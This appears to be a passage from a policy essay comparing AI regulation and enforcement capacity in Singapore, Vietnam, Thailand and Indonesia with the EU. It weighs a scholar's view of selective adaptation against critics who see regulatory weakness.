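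Funding and staffing support the critics' view, at least outside Singapore. Singapore plans to spend more than S$1 billion on public AI research by 2030, partly on responsible AI, according to The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026). It also has a testing institute and regulators with long records of enforcement. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025. Comparable figures for Vietnam, Thailand and Indonesia are hard to find, so any firm ranking of the three would be a guess.

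The countries' enforcement records are more informative. Vietnam's AI law still appears to have no schedule of fines. Thailand has fined companies under its data protection law, which also follows a European model, so a borrowed law can still be enforced. Indonesia has no data protection authority, yet it used an older platform law to get xAI to promise new safeguards. That supports Liu's claim that having a dedicated AI act is a poor measure of a state's ability to govern AI. Europe has capacity problems too. It postponed some of its own deadlines because the technical standards were not ready.

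Liu's account of selective adaptation is compatible with the critics' account of weakness, because a lack of capacity can be a reason to adapt. Both descriptions fit Vietnam, which dropped most of the duties on model makers that its officials would have struggled to enforce and kept filings that a website can process.

Liu's argument is more convincing for AI systems such as lending programs and chatbots, where the four countries made their own, differing choices. The critics are closer to the truth on frontier models. The binding duties to assess catastrophic risk come from Europe and the United States, and the four countries depend on those duties but have no say in them. Singapore has the most influence of the four, through testing and diplomacy, but even its government has to ask developers for information that the EU can demand.

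Liu also warns that members' ties to rival powers could split the idea of trustworthy AI in two, with one version based on how a system performs in tests and the other on where it comes from. Suppose a Thai ministry is choosing between Alibaba's Qwen and an American model to answer questions about pensions. Singapore's testing tools could show which model makes fewer mistakes in Thai, but that result might not decide the choice if a trade or security partner objected to Chinese technology.
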